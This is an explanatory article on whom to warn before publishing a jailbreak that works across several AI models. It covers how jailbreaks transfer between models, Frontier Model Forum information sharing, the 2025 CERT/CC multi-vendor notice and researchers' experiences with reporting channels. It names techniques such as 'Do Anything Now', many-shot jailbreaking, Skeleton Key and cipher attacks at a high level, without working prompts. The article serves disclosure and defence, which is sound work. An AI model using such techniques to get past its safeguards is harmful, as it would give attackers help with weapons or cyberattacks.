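# Whom to warn before publishing a jailbreak that works on many AI models

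## What a cross-model jailbreak is and what advance notice is for

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harms. Many also run classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block the harmful ones. A jailbreak surrounds a forbidden request with other text so that the model answers it anyway.

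Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. Whoever discovers one (the finder) can warn those companies before publishing, and has to decide which parties to tell in advance (the notification list). People who work on the problem disagree about how long that list should be. Some would tell only a few large developers, some would tell every affected provider, and others distrust private warnings altogether.

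### Universal and cross-model jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak works for many kinds of harmful request on one model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's early days. Users could add it to almost any question, including ones about hacking, chemical weapons or sexual content, and get an answer. Defences have improved a great deal since then, but universal jailbreaks still turn up. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to look.

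Other jailbreaks are narrow. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as routine defensive work, a borderline case that the safeguards blocked only as a precaution.

A cross-model jailbreak works, with little or no change, on models from several developers. In the best-known early demonstration, in 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues produced prompts using two openly available models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and then tried them on commercial ones. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports success rates of over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude-1 and over 85% on GPT-3.5. All three models are now obsolete. This showed that someone could find a jailbreak using a model on their own computer, then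 use it against a company's model without access to its internals.

A jailbreak can have either property without the other. A prompt that drew one kind of malware out of every chatbot on the market would be cross-model but narrow. The severity scales now in draft don't measure how many developers a jailbreak affects. The one that Anthropic is developing with industry partners scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could obtain it. CNAS proposes similar criteria, although it also wants the US government to test each reported jailbreak on models from across the industry. A high score on either scale therefore does little to help a finder decide how many companies to contact.

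### Why the same prompt works on different models

Developers build chat models in much the same way. They train them on large, overlapping bodies of text, then add safety training, usually with some mixture of sample refusals and ratings of better and worse answers. A model learns from these examples roughly which requests to answer and which to refuse. As CNAS points out, better data can make the model more accurate at this, but no model generalises perfectly from its examples. If two developers use similar training material, their models will plausibly fail on similar requests.

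*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers studied 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They gave each model 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, and collected ten answers to every prompt. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. The mean of the ten scores measured the jailbreak's strength on that model, and the highest score measured its success.

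They also needed to measure how alike two models are internally, so they gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded how it represented each one. Within each model, they linked each prompt to the 100 others whose representations were closest to its own. The similarity of two models is the number of links found in both, divided by the number found in either. Because the prompts were all harmless, the measure does not depend on how the models refuse.

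Strong jailbreaks transferred more reliably between similar models, and no pair of very similar models showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks, so a model may still be vulnerable to a jailbreak found on a very different one. The link between similarity and transfer was stronger among the larger models in the sample.

This evidence only shows a correlation. Angell and colleagues then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. The two models became more similar (in the largest case, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42), and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then worked more often on the original. This makes it much more likely that similarity is a cause of transfer. Developers often make small models in a similar way, by training them on the output of larger ones. A model that starts from another model's files begins with most of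 that model's weaknesses.

The study covers only bare open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, without the classifiers that surround many commercial services, so it explains why models share weaknesses better than it predicts which companies a given prompt will affect. Angell and colleagues call transfer highly inconsistent, especially against heavily safety-trained models. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, attributes the gains in robustness mainly to targeted spending on safeguards and finds only a mild benefit from greater capability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. A finder who has broken one model therefore has good reason to suspect that others are vulnerable,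 but cannot know which without testing them.

### How many parties one model reaches

A closed model stays under its developer's control even when other companies sell it. Customers can use Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly from Anthropic, but when the US government imposed export controls on the model in June 2026, Anthropic suspended access for all users at once.

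Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.3, spread differently. Meta publishes the model's files, and hosting platforms (services that run or distribute other developers' models) copy them. Large cloud providers and smaller hosts run the model on their own servers and sell access. Resellers buy that access and send requests to whichever host is cheapest that day. App makers use the model to build products such as tutoring services and customer-support bots, whose users may never learn which model they are using. Other developers train the model further and release the altered version under a new name. Universities, companies and hobbyists run private copies on their own machines. Meta cannot recall the old version, even if it releases a better one.

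*Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the vulnerability disclosure project disclose.io, calls universal jailbreaks of leading models "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs" and adds that open weights lead to altered copies that no one controls. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes one way to coordinate. A central body would tag each report with the models it concerns, and interested parties would subscribe to tags. Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". Hosts and app makers could presumably subscribe too, but someone with a private copy on a laptop probably would not.

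Even the parties that a finder can identify often have no channel for receiving a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind. Only 18% addressed AI security in their policies. Model extraction, the theft of a model by querying it, was in scope 90% of the time, compared with 27% for jailbreaks.

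### The steps of coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure means first telling the people who can fix a flaw, then publishing after an agreed time. The practice comes from software security, where the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled such cases since 1988. The reason for it, according to CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD*, is that public knowledge of a flaw can help attackers if the people running the affected systems have no remedy. Advance notice gives time to prepare one. Warning someone who cannot use that time does not help prepare a remedy, and it adds one more person who knows about the flaw before publication.

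For a cross-model jailbreak the process has six steps.

1. Discovery. The finder comes across a prompt that works on one model. A single harmful answer is weak evidence, because a model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt. The finder needs a success rate over many attempts.

2. Testing on other models. Someone who finds a flaw in a piece of shared software can look up which products contain it. A jailbreak has no equivalent, so the finder has to try the prompt on one model after another. This carries some legal risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that probing for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies, and that the usual legal protections for security researchers may not clearly apply.

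3. Notice. The finder reports to everyone on the notification list, either directly or through a coordinator, a neutral body that passes the report to the affected companies. Staged notice is also possible, with different recipients learning different amounts at different times. The order of reporting can matter more than one would expect. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for certain jailbreaks under non-disclosure agreements, and according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave those agreements leave it unclear whether a finder may then tell a second developer. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 expressly allows it.

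4. Embargo. The recipients keep the flaw secret for an agreed period, which under the older software norms ran to a few months. The embargo fails if someone leaks the flaw. It also loses much of its value through rediscovery, when someone else finds the same flaw independently in the meantime.

5. Fix. Each recipient checks the report, weighs it against its other work, and then builds and tests a remedy.

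6. Publication. The finder describes the flaw in public and takes credit for it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have finders describe their work at a high level and keep the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential.

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets out much the same sequence for software, except that publication comes before deployment, because users have to hear about a patch before they can install it. A company that runs its own model can deploy a fix before the public knows anything was wrong. Open-weight models are closer to ordinary software, since the people running copies have to learn of a fix and choose to apply it.

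The process also gets harder with more recipients. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a tool for reporting flaws in AI systems, describes flaws that affect several systems at once as particularly difficult. It points to Vultron, an existing formal protocol for coordinating a case among many vendors and coordinators. WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026) summarises advice from US agencies and their foreign partners that companies can use an outside coordinator instead of, or alongside, their own programme.

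### What a fix does

To patch software, an engineer typically finds and replaces the faulty code, and the attack stops working wherever someone installs the patch. A language model has no faulty line to replace, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that the developer set through training. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists the possible remedies as retraining the model, modifying its architecture or redefining its purpose. A company will be reluctant to do any of these in response to one report.

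Developers often respond to a jailbreak by adding a safeguard around the model instead of changing the model itself. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The work took a little over two weeks. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Anthropic describes no change to the model itself, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

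How much one fix can cover is disputed. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The two positions are partly compatible, since a good classifier can stop a technique and its close variants fairly quickly while the weakness that made the technique possible stays in the model for years. Angell and colleagues similarly conclude that safeguards trained into a model will remain vulnerable, and they recommend classifiers outside it. Some jailbreaks are harder to fix, and Anthropic's draft severity scale lets assessors raise the rating of one that exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch.

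If the finder waits for developers to remove the underlying cause, publication may never come, so a sensible embargo ends when the main recipients can block the technique. Even that is hard for outsiders to confirm. Cattell and colleagues observe that users of a hosted model cannot see which version they are using, and that nobody outside can reproduce the original problem after a fix. The finder can check that the old prompt now fails, but that does not show whether a reworded version would work.

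### An invented example

Suppose an independent researcher finds a prompt that works as a universal jailbreak on each of five models. Two are closed models from American frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models. Both labs run classifiers and accept jailbreak reports. The third belongs to an API provider, a company that runs a model itself and sells access to it over the internet. This provider has thirty employees, no classifier and no address for security reports. The fourth is an open-weight model that twelve platforms host and that people have downloaded many thousands of times. The fifth comes from a Chinese lab, which runs it on its own servers and is subject to Chinese law.

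The finder could write only to the two frontier labs, or to all five developers. Adding the twelve hosts would bring the number of letters to seventeen, and the finder might also write to governments and a coordinator. No list could include the people who hold private copies of the fourth model, because nobody knows who they are.

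## The case for telling only a few large developers

In the invented example, a finder who writes only to the two American frontier labs leaves three other affected developers and twelve hosting platforms uninformed. That can still be the right decision, depending on how much damage a jailbreak of the other models could do and whether the uninformed parties would do enough with a warning to justify the added risk of a leak.

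### Capability, speed and secrecy

A jailbreak can only unlock what a model can do. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools therefore counts as informational, whatever its other features. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

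Frontier models are the obvious place to start. In June 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5, which is on general release, is the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards. A jailbreak that removed those safeguards entirely would give the public abilities that no other available model offered. An attacker who jailbroke a small provider's ageing chatbot would gain little that a free model doesn't already offer.

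Large developers can also act quickly when they choose to. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It is creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also promises to begin deploying preliminary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

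Other large companies have given less evidence of this. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), like Google, exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several frontier labs and has personal contacts at others. The labs listen to it, but they dispute its severity ratings and set their own timetables for fixes. A company with a large staff can fix a jailbreak quickly but won't necessarily do so, so a finder should consider how the company has handled earlier reports as well as its size.

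The case for secrecy is stronger for jailbreaks than for most software flaws, because someone who obtains a working prompt can often just paste it in, while exploiting a software flaw usually requires writing a program. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability and one that is already public scores the maximum, so a leak alone can make a jailbreak more severe. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to an open-source security mailing list, Dahlman (2026) advises finders to "assume that any person who receives content will potentially leak it".

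Dahlman's warning is about people, and hundreds of people at a single company may be able to see a report. Warning two large labs could expose a jailbreak to more people than warning five small ones. The secrecy argument therefore supports a short list only if the recipients also limit which of their employees can see the report.

### Briefings before publication in 2023 and 2024

Finders were already warning developers privately before any formal arrangement existed. They generally told the companies whose models they had tested.

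In the 2023 study *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues transferred prompts from open models to commercial ones. They say they gave advance notice to the companies hosting the large closed models they had attacked. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* names the recipients as Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The center employed one of the researchers, so it was in a position to know. Its list is slightly broader than the researchers' description, since Meta's Llama 2 was an open-weight model. Neither account mentions notifying the makers of Vicuna and Guanaco, the models used to produce the prompts.

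After the companies took preliminary measures, the researchers published their method and code. They argued that the techniques were simple, that similar ones had already appeared, and that any dedicated team would eventually find them. They expected some of the exact prompts to stop working but did not know whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* followed a similar course in April 2024. The technique worked on Anthropic's models and on other companies'. Anthropic briefed other developers in advance and shared the details confidentially with academics and competitors. It also held a meeting with many model providers about the flaw and possible defences. In one test, altering the prompt before it reached the model cut the technique's success rate from 61% to 2%, so the recipients had a specific defence to try. Anthropic has not published a list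 of the companies it briefed.

Anthropic said it published because it wanted other researchers to help find a fix and thought someone else would probably discover the technique soon. It also judged that the models of the time did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks.

The widest of these briefings came from Microsoft. In tests during April and May 2024, its researchers found that a jailbreak called Skeleton Key worked on seven models from six other developers: Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. Microsoft says in *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* that it shared the research with the affected vendors before publication. Mistral, which is French, and Cohere, which is Canadian, are much smaller than the other four, but Microsoft evidently thought it practical to include them.

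These cases show that competitors will warn one another, and that a finder needn't write dozens of letters to tell every developer whose model failed a test. They are weaker evidence about how to handle a jailbreak now. Anthropic's case for publishing relied heavily on its 2024 judgement about catastrophic risk, and by 2026 the company was restricting Mythos 5 to selected partners because of what attackers could do with it. Publishing a jailbreak of that model in full a few weeks after a private briefing would be much harder to defend.

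The arrangements have also become more formal. Anthropic's undated statement *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes a pilot process through which AI labs would tell one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them. Anthropic admitted that nobody yet knew the best way to run one. Six companies later gave such a process a legal basis.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

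Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI. The Forum had already helped notify researchers at member firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement in which only member firms take part. They share information about vulnerabilities in models, including jailbreaks; threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to break into or manipulate a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The purpose is to manage serious risks to national security and public safety, so the agreement presumably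 doesn't cover a jailbreak that only makes chatbots swear.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that keeping the exchange narrow brings together the teams that build defences and gives them information they can use. A broader exchange could overwhelm those teams with reports not clearly relevant to their work. Companies also share less when they fear that regulators, competitors or people suing them will use what they disclose.

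The agreement addresses some of those fears. Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as using a jailbreak to test their own models or improve their defences. The Forum also built legal and technical systems to protect trade secrets and to keep the exchanges within competition law, which can restrict private dealings between rivals. Six companies with large legal departments can negotiate terms like these, but extending them to every small API provider would be slow, and enforcing them would be even harder.

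This is a case for a small group of companies sharing information with each other. The Forum does not argue that an outsider who finds a jailbreak should tell only its members. It also warns that a badly designed system can fail to get information to the people who need it most, which is the usual objection to short lists.

By February 2026 the members had used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and "jailbreak repositories", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. A repository gives a developer more material for training a classifier than a single report does, but it would also do far more damage if it leaked. In the same update the Forum announced plans to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and it repeated the plan in May. The Forum's *Publications*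 page, with entries up to the end of July 2026, lists no results from the pilot or announcement of new signatories.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Forum has also proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks, modelled on the standard one for software flaws. A common rating could help members agree on which reports need attention first.

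The Forum has not published the text of the agreement, how many reports members have exchanged, or how long fixes took. It also hasn't said whether a member must pass on a report it receives from an outsider. The Forum calls the first year's results promising and credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms, but it has given no figures that would let outsiders judge their size. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. Six competitors can exchange jailbreaks under agreed rules, but there is no public evidence yet that this helps them fix jailbreaks faster.

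The Fable 5 case in June 2026 gives some reason for doubt. Amazon and Anthropic were both members, and Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to the Miami Herald (2026), Amazon engineers took their report to the US Commerce Department on June 12, and Anthropic's two newest models went offline within hours. Anthropic complained at the time that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, although the company had reviewed a report that it believed had led to the decision. If these accounts are right, belonging to the same small group did not ensure that Anthropic got a clear private warning before the government acted.

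### The linux-distros mailing list

Software security has a longer-running example of a closed list. Many organisations release their own versions of Linux, a free operating system. These versions, called distributions, share most of their components, so one flaw can affect dozens of them. A private mailing list called linux-distros lets their security teams prepare updates before the public hears about a flaw.

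Membership depends mainly on whether a distribution can use early notice. It must have users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within ten days. It should also follow public security discussions, since a team that ignores published flaws would gain little from early notice of unpublished ones. A distribution that only rebuilds another one's product normally can't join unless it can show that early notice would help it release fixes sooner. These conditions don't set a minimum size.

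Members must also limit who sees the information within their own organisations. In a 2017 discussion, one participant argued that a secret flaw "might as well be public" if a company records it in a bug tracker that all its staff can read. Solar Designer (2017), in *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists*, thought this was an exaggeration but confirmed that such a tracker would break the list's rules. A frontier lab could follow the same rule by keeping a jailbreak report within the team that will fix it.

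The list also keeps embargoes short. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum of 14 days, with less than seven preferred. Dahlman's post shows that the 14-day limit still applied in April 2026. When the embargo ends, the details must go to a public list at once, so members cannot keep a flaw secret indefinitely.

Developers normally have more than those 14 days to produce a fix. Someone who finds a flaw in the kernel, the core of Linux, must first tell the kernel's own security team and wait for it to produce a fix before writing to linux-distros. Kernel developers have worked for about three months on a single difficult problem. The members of linux-distros, the wider list, mostly need time to check, package and release a finished fix.

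A cross-model jailbreak has no equivalent of the kernel team, because each developer trains its own model and builds its own safeguards. A 14-day embargo starting on the day of notice could have ended before Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 was ready, even though the company had a large safeguards team and strong reasons to hurry.

The order of notice used for kernel flaws applies to jailbreaks better than the time limit does. Only a very small group knows about a kernel flaw during the hardest and slowest work. A larger closed group then gets some warning before the public does. The linux-distros example supports a short list at the start of an embargo, but it also suggests adding capable recipients before the end.

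### What happens to developers outside the circle

If the finder tells only two frontier labs and then publishes, every other affected developer learns of the jailbreak when attackers do. Attackers can try a published prompt within minutes, but the thirty-person API provider in the example has no classifier and may need weeks to build one. Once the prompt stops working on the two best-defended models, attackers also have an obvious reason to try it on the others.

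How much it matters to leave a developer off the list depends partly on how far behind its models are. Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report showed that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and several older American models could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic took this as evidence that the jailbreak was minor, and for that task it probably was. But the result also means that a developer outside the Forum had a model as useful to an attacker on that task as the one the US government had just restricted. An argument for leaving Moonshot out because its model is less capable would have to rest on harder tasks, where Fable 5 was still ahead.

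Forum membership is also a poor guide to how strong a model's safeguards are. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) measured what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 could each be broken for under $300. Google belongs to the Forum but SpaceXAI does not, so a finder who notified only Forum members would have missed one of the frontier models that most needed better protection.

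If anyone can break a model for under $300, one more jailbreak adds little danger, so warning the developer does little good. Advance notice helps a company most when its defences would otherwise hold. This favours warning only the developers of well-defended models, although it is uncomfortable to give the least help to users of the weakest ones. The argument also assumes that a developer would respond to a warning by blocking only that prompt. A company might instead realise that it needs a proper classifier, particularly if the finder explains how other developers stopped the technique.

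The finder could also reduce the harm by publishing only a general description, without the working prompt, so that attackers have less to copy. This helps with complicated jailbreaks but not with simple ones such as many-shot jailbreaking, which a capable reader can reconstruct from a short description. It also leaves the excluded developers without the examples they need to test a fix, unless the finder sends them the details separately.

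A second round of private notice would address the problem more directly. The finder could tell the most exposed frontier labs first and then, a week or two before publication, tell other developers that can act on the information. Only a small group would know about the jailbreak for most of the embargo. The second group would have less time, but it could start from defences that the first had already tested, as the companies at Anthropic's 2024 meeting could.

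The Forum's planned pilot would close only part of this gap. It starts with other frontier AI companies, so it might eventually reach SpaceXAI, but the small API provider and the twelve hosts in the example would still have to wait for publication.

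## The case for telling every affected provider

Most of the people a jailbreak harms have never dealt with the company whose model it works on. If someone gets a chatbot to write phishing emails, the victims are the people who receive them. They are harmed the same way whether the emails came from a frontier lab's model or from one served by the thirty-person API provider in the invented example. An attacker whose prompt stops working on ChatGPT can try another service, so warning only the best-known companies may do little to protect victims.

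In ordinary software, the usual argument for warning many vendors is that a small company's users deserve the same protection as a large company's. For jailbreaks, this argument applies to businesses that build on a small provider's model, though it fits less well overall because the user is often the attacker. A tutoring company, for example, could lose its customers if a weakness in the provider's model led its chatbot to explain how to make a bomb.

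Both arguments are strongest for harms that many models can help with, such as phishing, fraud and simple malware, and weaker for the hardest tasks.

### Why one company's fix does not protect the others

CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD*, part of its guide to coordinated disclosure, distinguishes two ways one flaw can affect many companies. In a vertical supply chain, many products contain the same faulty component, so one company writes the fix and the others install it. In a horizontal supply chain, several companies have the same flaw in products they built themselves, and each has to write its own fix. Horizontal cases are rare in software and especially hard to coordinate. The flaws found in 2002 in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, remain among the most complex cases CERT/CC has handled.

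A cross-model jailbreak is a horizontal case, so warning OpenAI alone does not help Mistral protect its service. An open-weight model adds a vertical chain. In the invented example, the five developers each need their own fix, and the twelve hosts depend partly on whatever the fourth developer produces. One reason to tell hosts early is that they can put a classifier in front of the model without waiting for its developer, an option that users of a faulty software component often lack.

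When a finder tells one company about a flaw but leaves out others that have it, those others may not know they have a problem, and customers may not understand when anyone has fixed it. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, describes this problem in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). Its remedy is for the finder, or the first company to receive the report, to bring in a coordinator.

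FIRST also warns that one company's published fix can reveal the same flaw in other companies' products. This danger is smaller for jailbreaks because attackers can take a software patch apart to see what it changed, but a new classifier stays on the company's servers and they see only a refusal.

The same difference means a long list of recipients causes fewer problems for jailbreaks than for software. CERT/CC says a coordinator is almost guaranteed either to miss some downstream vendor or to have companies with finished fixes waiting for slower ones. Companies that run their own models can each switch on a defence as soon as it works, without waiting for the others, and a slow recipient delays publication only if the finder agrees to wait.

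FIRST gives two examples of what can happen when makers of similar products don't communicate. Someone discovered httpoxy, a flaw in a common method of running programs on web servers, in 2001. Others rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated which similar products it affected until 2016, when an exploit was already circulating. That investigation led to 14 separate entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. The other example concerns DNS, which translates website names into numerical addresses. One DNS program had a defence against a particular attack in 1999, but many others lacked it until 2008, when someone demonstrated the attack in practice.

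The DNS example is weaker support for warning a long list of providers than it seems. People had stressed the importance of the defence on public mailing lists, so the other developers had years to learn about it, but they acted only after they saw a working attack. A finder who wants a small provider to respond should therefore send evidence that the jailbreak works on that provider's model. A general bulletin about a jailbreak of someone else's model will probably achieve much less.

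### The CERT/CC notice of April 2025

CERT/CC has publicly handled at least one cross-model jailbreak case, VU#667211. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques, one from David Kuzsmar and one from Jacob Liddle. Kuzsmar's worked on services from eight companies and Liddle's on services from seven of those eight, with almost identical wording each time. CERT/CC notified seven of the companies, on three different dates, before publishing on April 25, 2025.

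| Company | Date told | Days of notice | Techniques that worked | Statement published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | both | yes |
| Anthropic | March 6 | 50 | both | no |
| Google | March 6 | 50 | both | no |
| Mistral AI | March 6 | 50 | both | no |
| OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | both | no |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | Kuzsmar's only | no |
| X | April 8 | 17 | both | no |
| Microsoft | no entry | unknown | both | no |

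This list included DeepSeek, Mistral and X, which were not members of the Frontier Model Forum. CERT/CC mentions no leak during the 50 days. This is fair evidence that one coordinator can warn competitors in several countries about the same jailbreak.

The companies did not get equal notice, however. X had 17 days, about a third as long as the five companies that CERT/CC told first. Anthropic later needed a little over two weeks to train a classifier against a single technique, so 17 days would have left even a well-staffed company little time to spare. CERT/CC doesn't explain why it told X later. It listed Grok under X, the social network, although xAI develops the model, so working out whom to contact may have caused part of the delay.

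More strangely, CERT/CC names Microsoft's Copilot as vulnerable to both techniques but has no entry for Microsoft, so there is no public sign that anyone warned the company. Copilot relied on OpenAI's models, and CERT/CC may have assumed that warning OpenAI was enough. That would have been true if OpenAI had changed the underlying model, but a filter around ChatGPT would not necessarily have covered Copilot.

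No hosting platform is on the list either, although DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta all publish open-weight models that other companies can host. If the techniques also worked on those hosted copies, the hosts learned about them on April 25 with everyone else.

It is hard to tell how much the notice achieved. CERT/CC says various affected vendors provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but in six of the seven entries it reports having received no statement from the company. Perhaps some companies replied privately or answered the finders directly. CERT/CC doesn't say which companies made changes or what they changed.

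The only published statement is from DeepSeek and is dated March 27, three weeks after the notice. DeepSeek's entry lists the company as "not affected" by Kuzsmar's technique, but the statement does not deny that the technique worked. DeepSeek considered it a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw, and said the internal settings its model had apparently revealed were hallucinations. It also promised to keep improving its safeguards. Companies that disagree about whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability may mean different things when they report that they are unaffected.

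CERT/CC described both jailbreaks as low severity on their own, although it thought the risk was higher because they affected so many services. The case therefore gives a finder some confidence about circulating a minor jailbreak widely, but much less about circulating one that could help with a biological weapon.

### What finders heard back

A finder without a coordinator has to locate the right address at each company and hope someone reads the report. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) describes doing this with three companies after jailbreaking models from each.

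Rivasseau, a researcher at McGill University, wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on May 20, and received no meaningful feedback. Rivasseau then emailed safety researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers. One answered, accepted a detailed report and promised to pass it to the relevant teams. OpenAI responded within days to a report sent through its content form. Its support staff received a full transcript and said they had forwarded the findings to the people responsible. Google did not reply to either of two reports sent through the feedback tool in Gemini, its chatbot. Rivasseau held back the findings at first to give all three companies time to work on a fix.

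A finder would not have predicted these results from the companies' published rules. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) excludes jailbreaks from the company's public reward scheme, yet OpenAI gave Rivasseau the best response of the three. DeepSeek had no bounty for universal jailbreaks in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), but it was the only company whose reply CERT/CC published. A finder shouldn't drop a company from the list just because its policy excludes jailbreaks.

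Anthropic had an email address for jailbreak reports. The rules of its public bug bounty give the address right after stating that jailbreaks are out of scope, and an earlier disclosure policy, which the company closed in May 2026, also gave it. The address was evidently easy to miss, since Rivasseau found no channel for jailbreaks beyond the user-safety one.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is slightly too strong for Anthropic, because the email address existed. In an update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on public forums, though neither route helps a researcher who can't find it.

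Google has the opposite problem. Anyone using Gemini can find its feedback buttons, but they are a poor way to report a jailbreak. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, one let them mark an answer as unsafe but provided no acknowledgement or way to track the complaint. Another led to a form for reporting unlawful content, which carried a warning that Google might take no action. Neither let them describe the method used to get the answer. A developer that receives only the harmful answer has much less information for training a classifier.

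In October 2025, Barton-Cooper got an automated reply from the same safety inbox to which xAI's public contact file directs jailbreak reports, so a wrong address does not explain the response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies may ignore reports for legal reasons. They cite a 2024 warning by legal scholars that a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence in court. If so, sending every affected company a dated report would also make it harder for any of them to claim later that it did not know about the risk.

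Companies have been slow to respond to such reports before. Piao and colleagues recall that when Boucher and colleagues reported a weakness in several companies' commercial language systems, they received little response, and most of the companies did not fix it at the time.

These are only a few cases, and most of the accounts come from the finders. Still, they suggest that an unanswered report is the worst result for a finder with many providers to warn. Someone at the company may now know about the jailbreak, but the finder can't tell whether anyone is fixing it. It would be safer to leave the prompt out of the first message, describe the kind of harm and the affected model, and send the working details once a person on the right team replies.

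### Providers that are hard to reach

Small companies are less likely than large developers to have a suitable reporting channel. Piao and colleagues sorted their 264 AI companies by how they treat reports of AI flaws. Only 46, typically model developers, explained which reports they would accept. Another 115, typically makers of generative AI apps, took vulnerability reports but did not mention AI. The remaining 103 rejected AI reports or had no reporting channel at all. Telling every affected provider would therefore often mean searching for individual staff members, as Rivasseau had to do at Anthropic.

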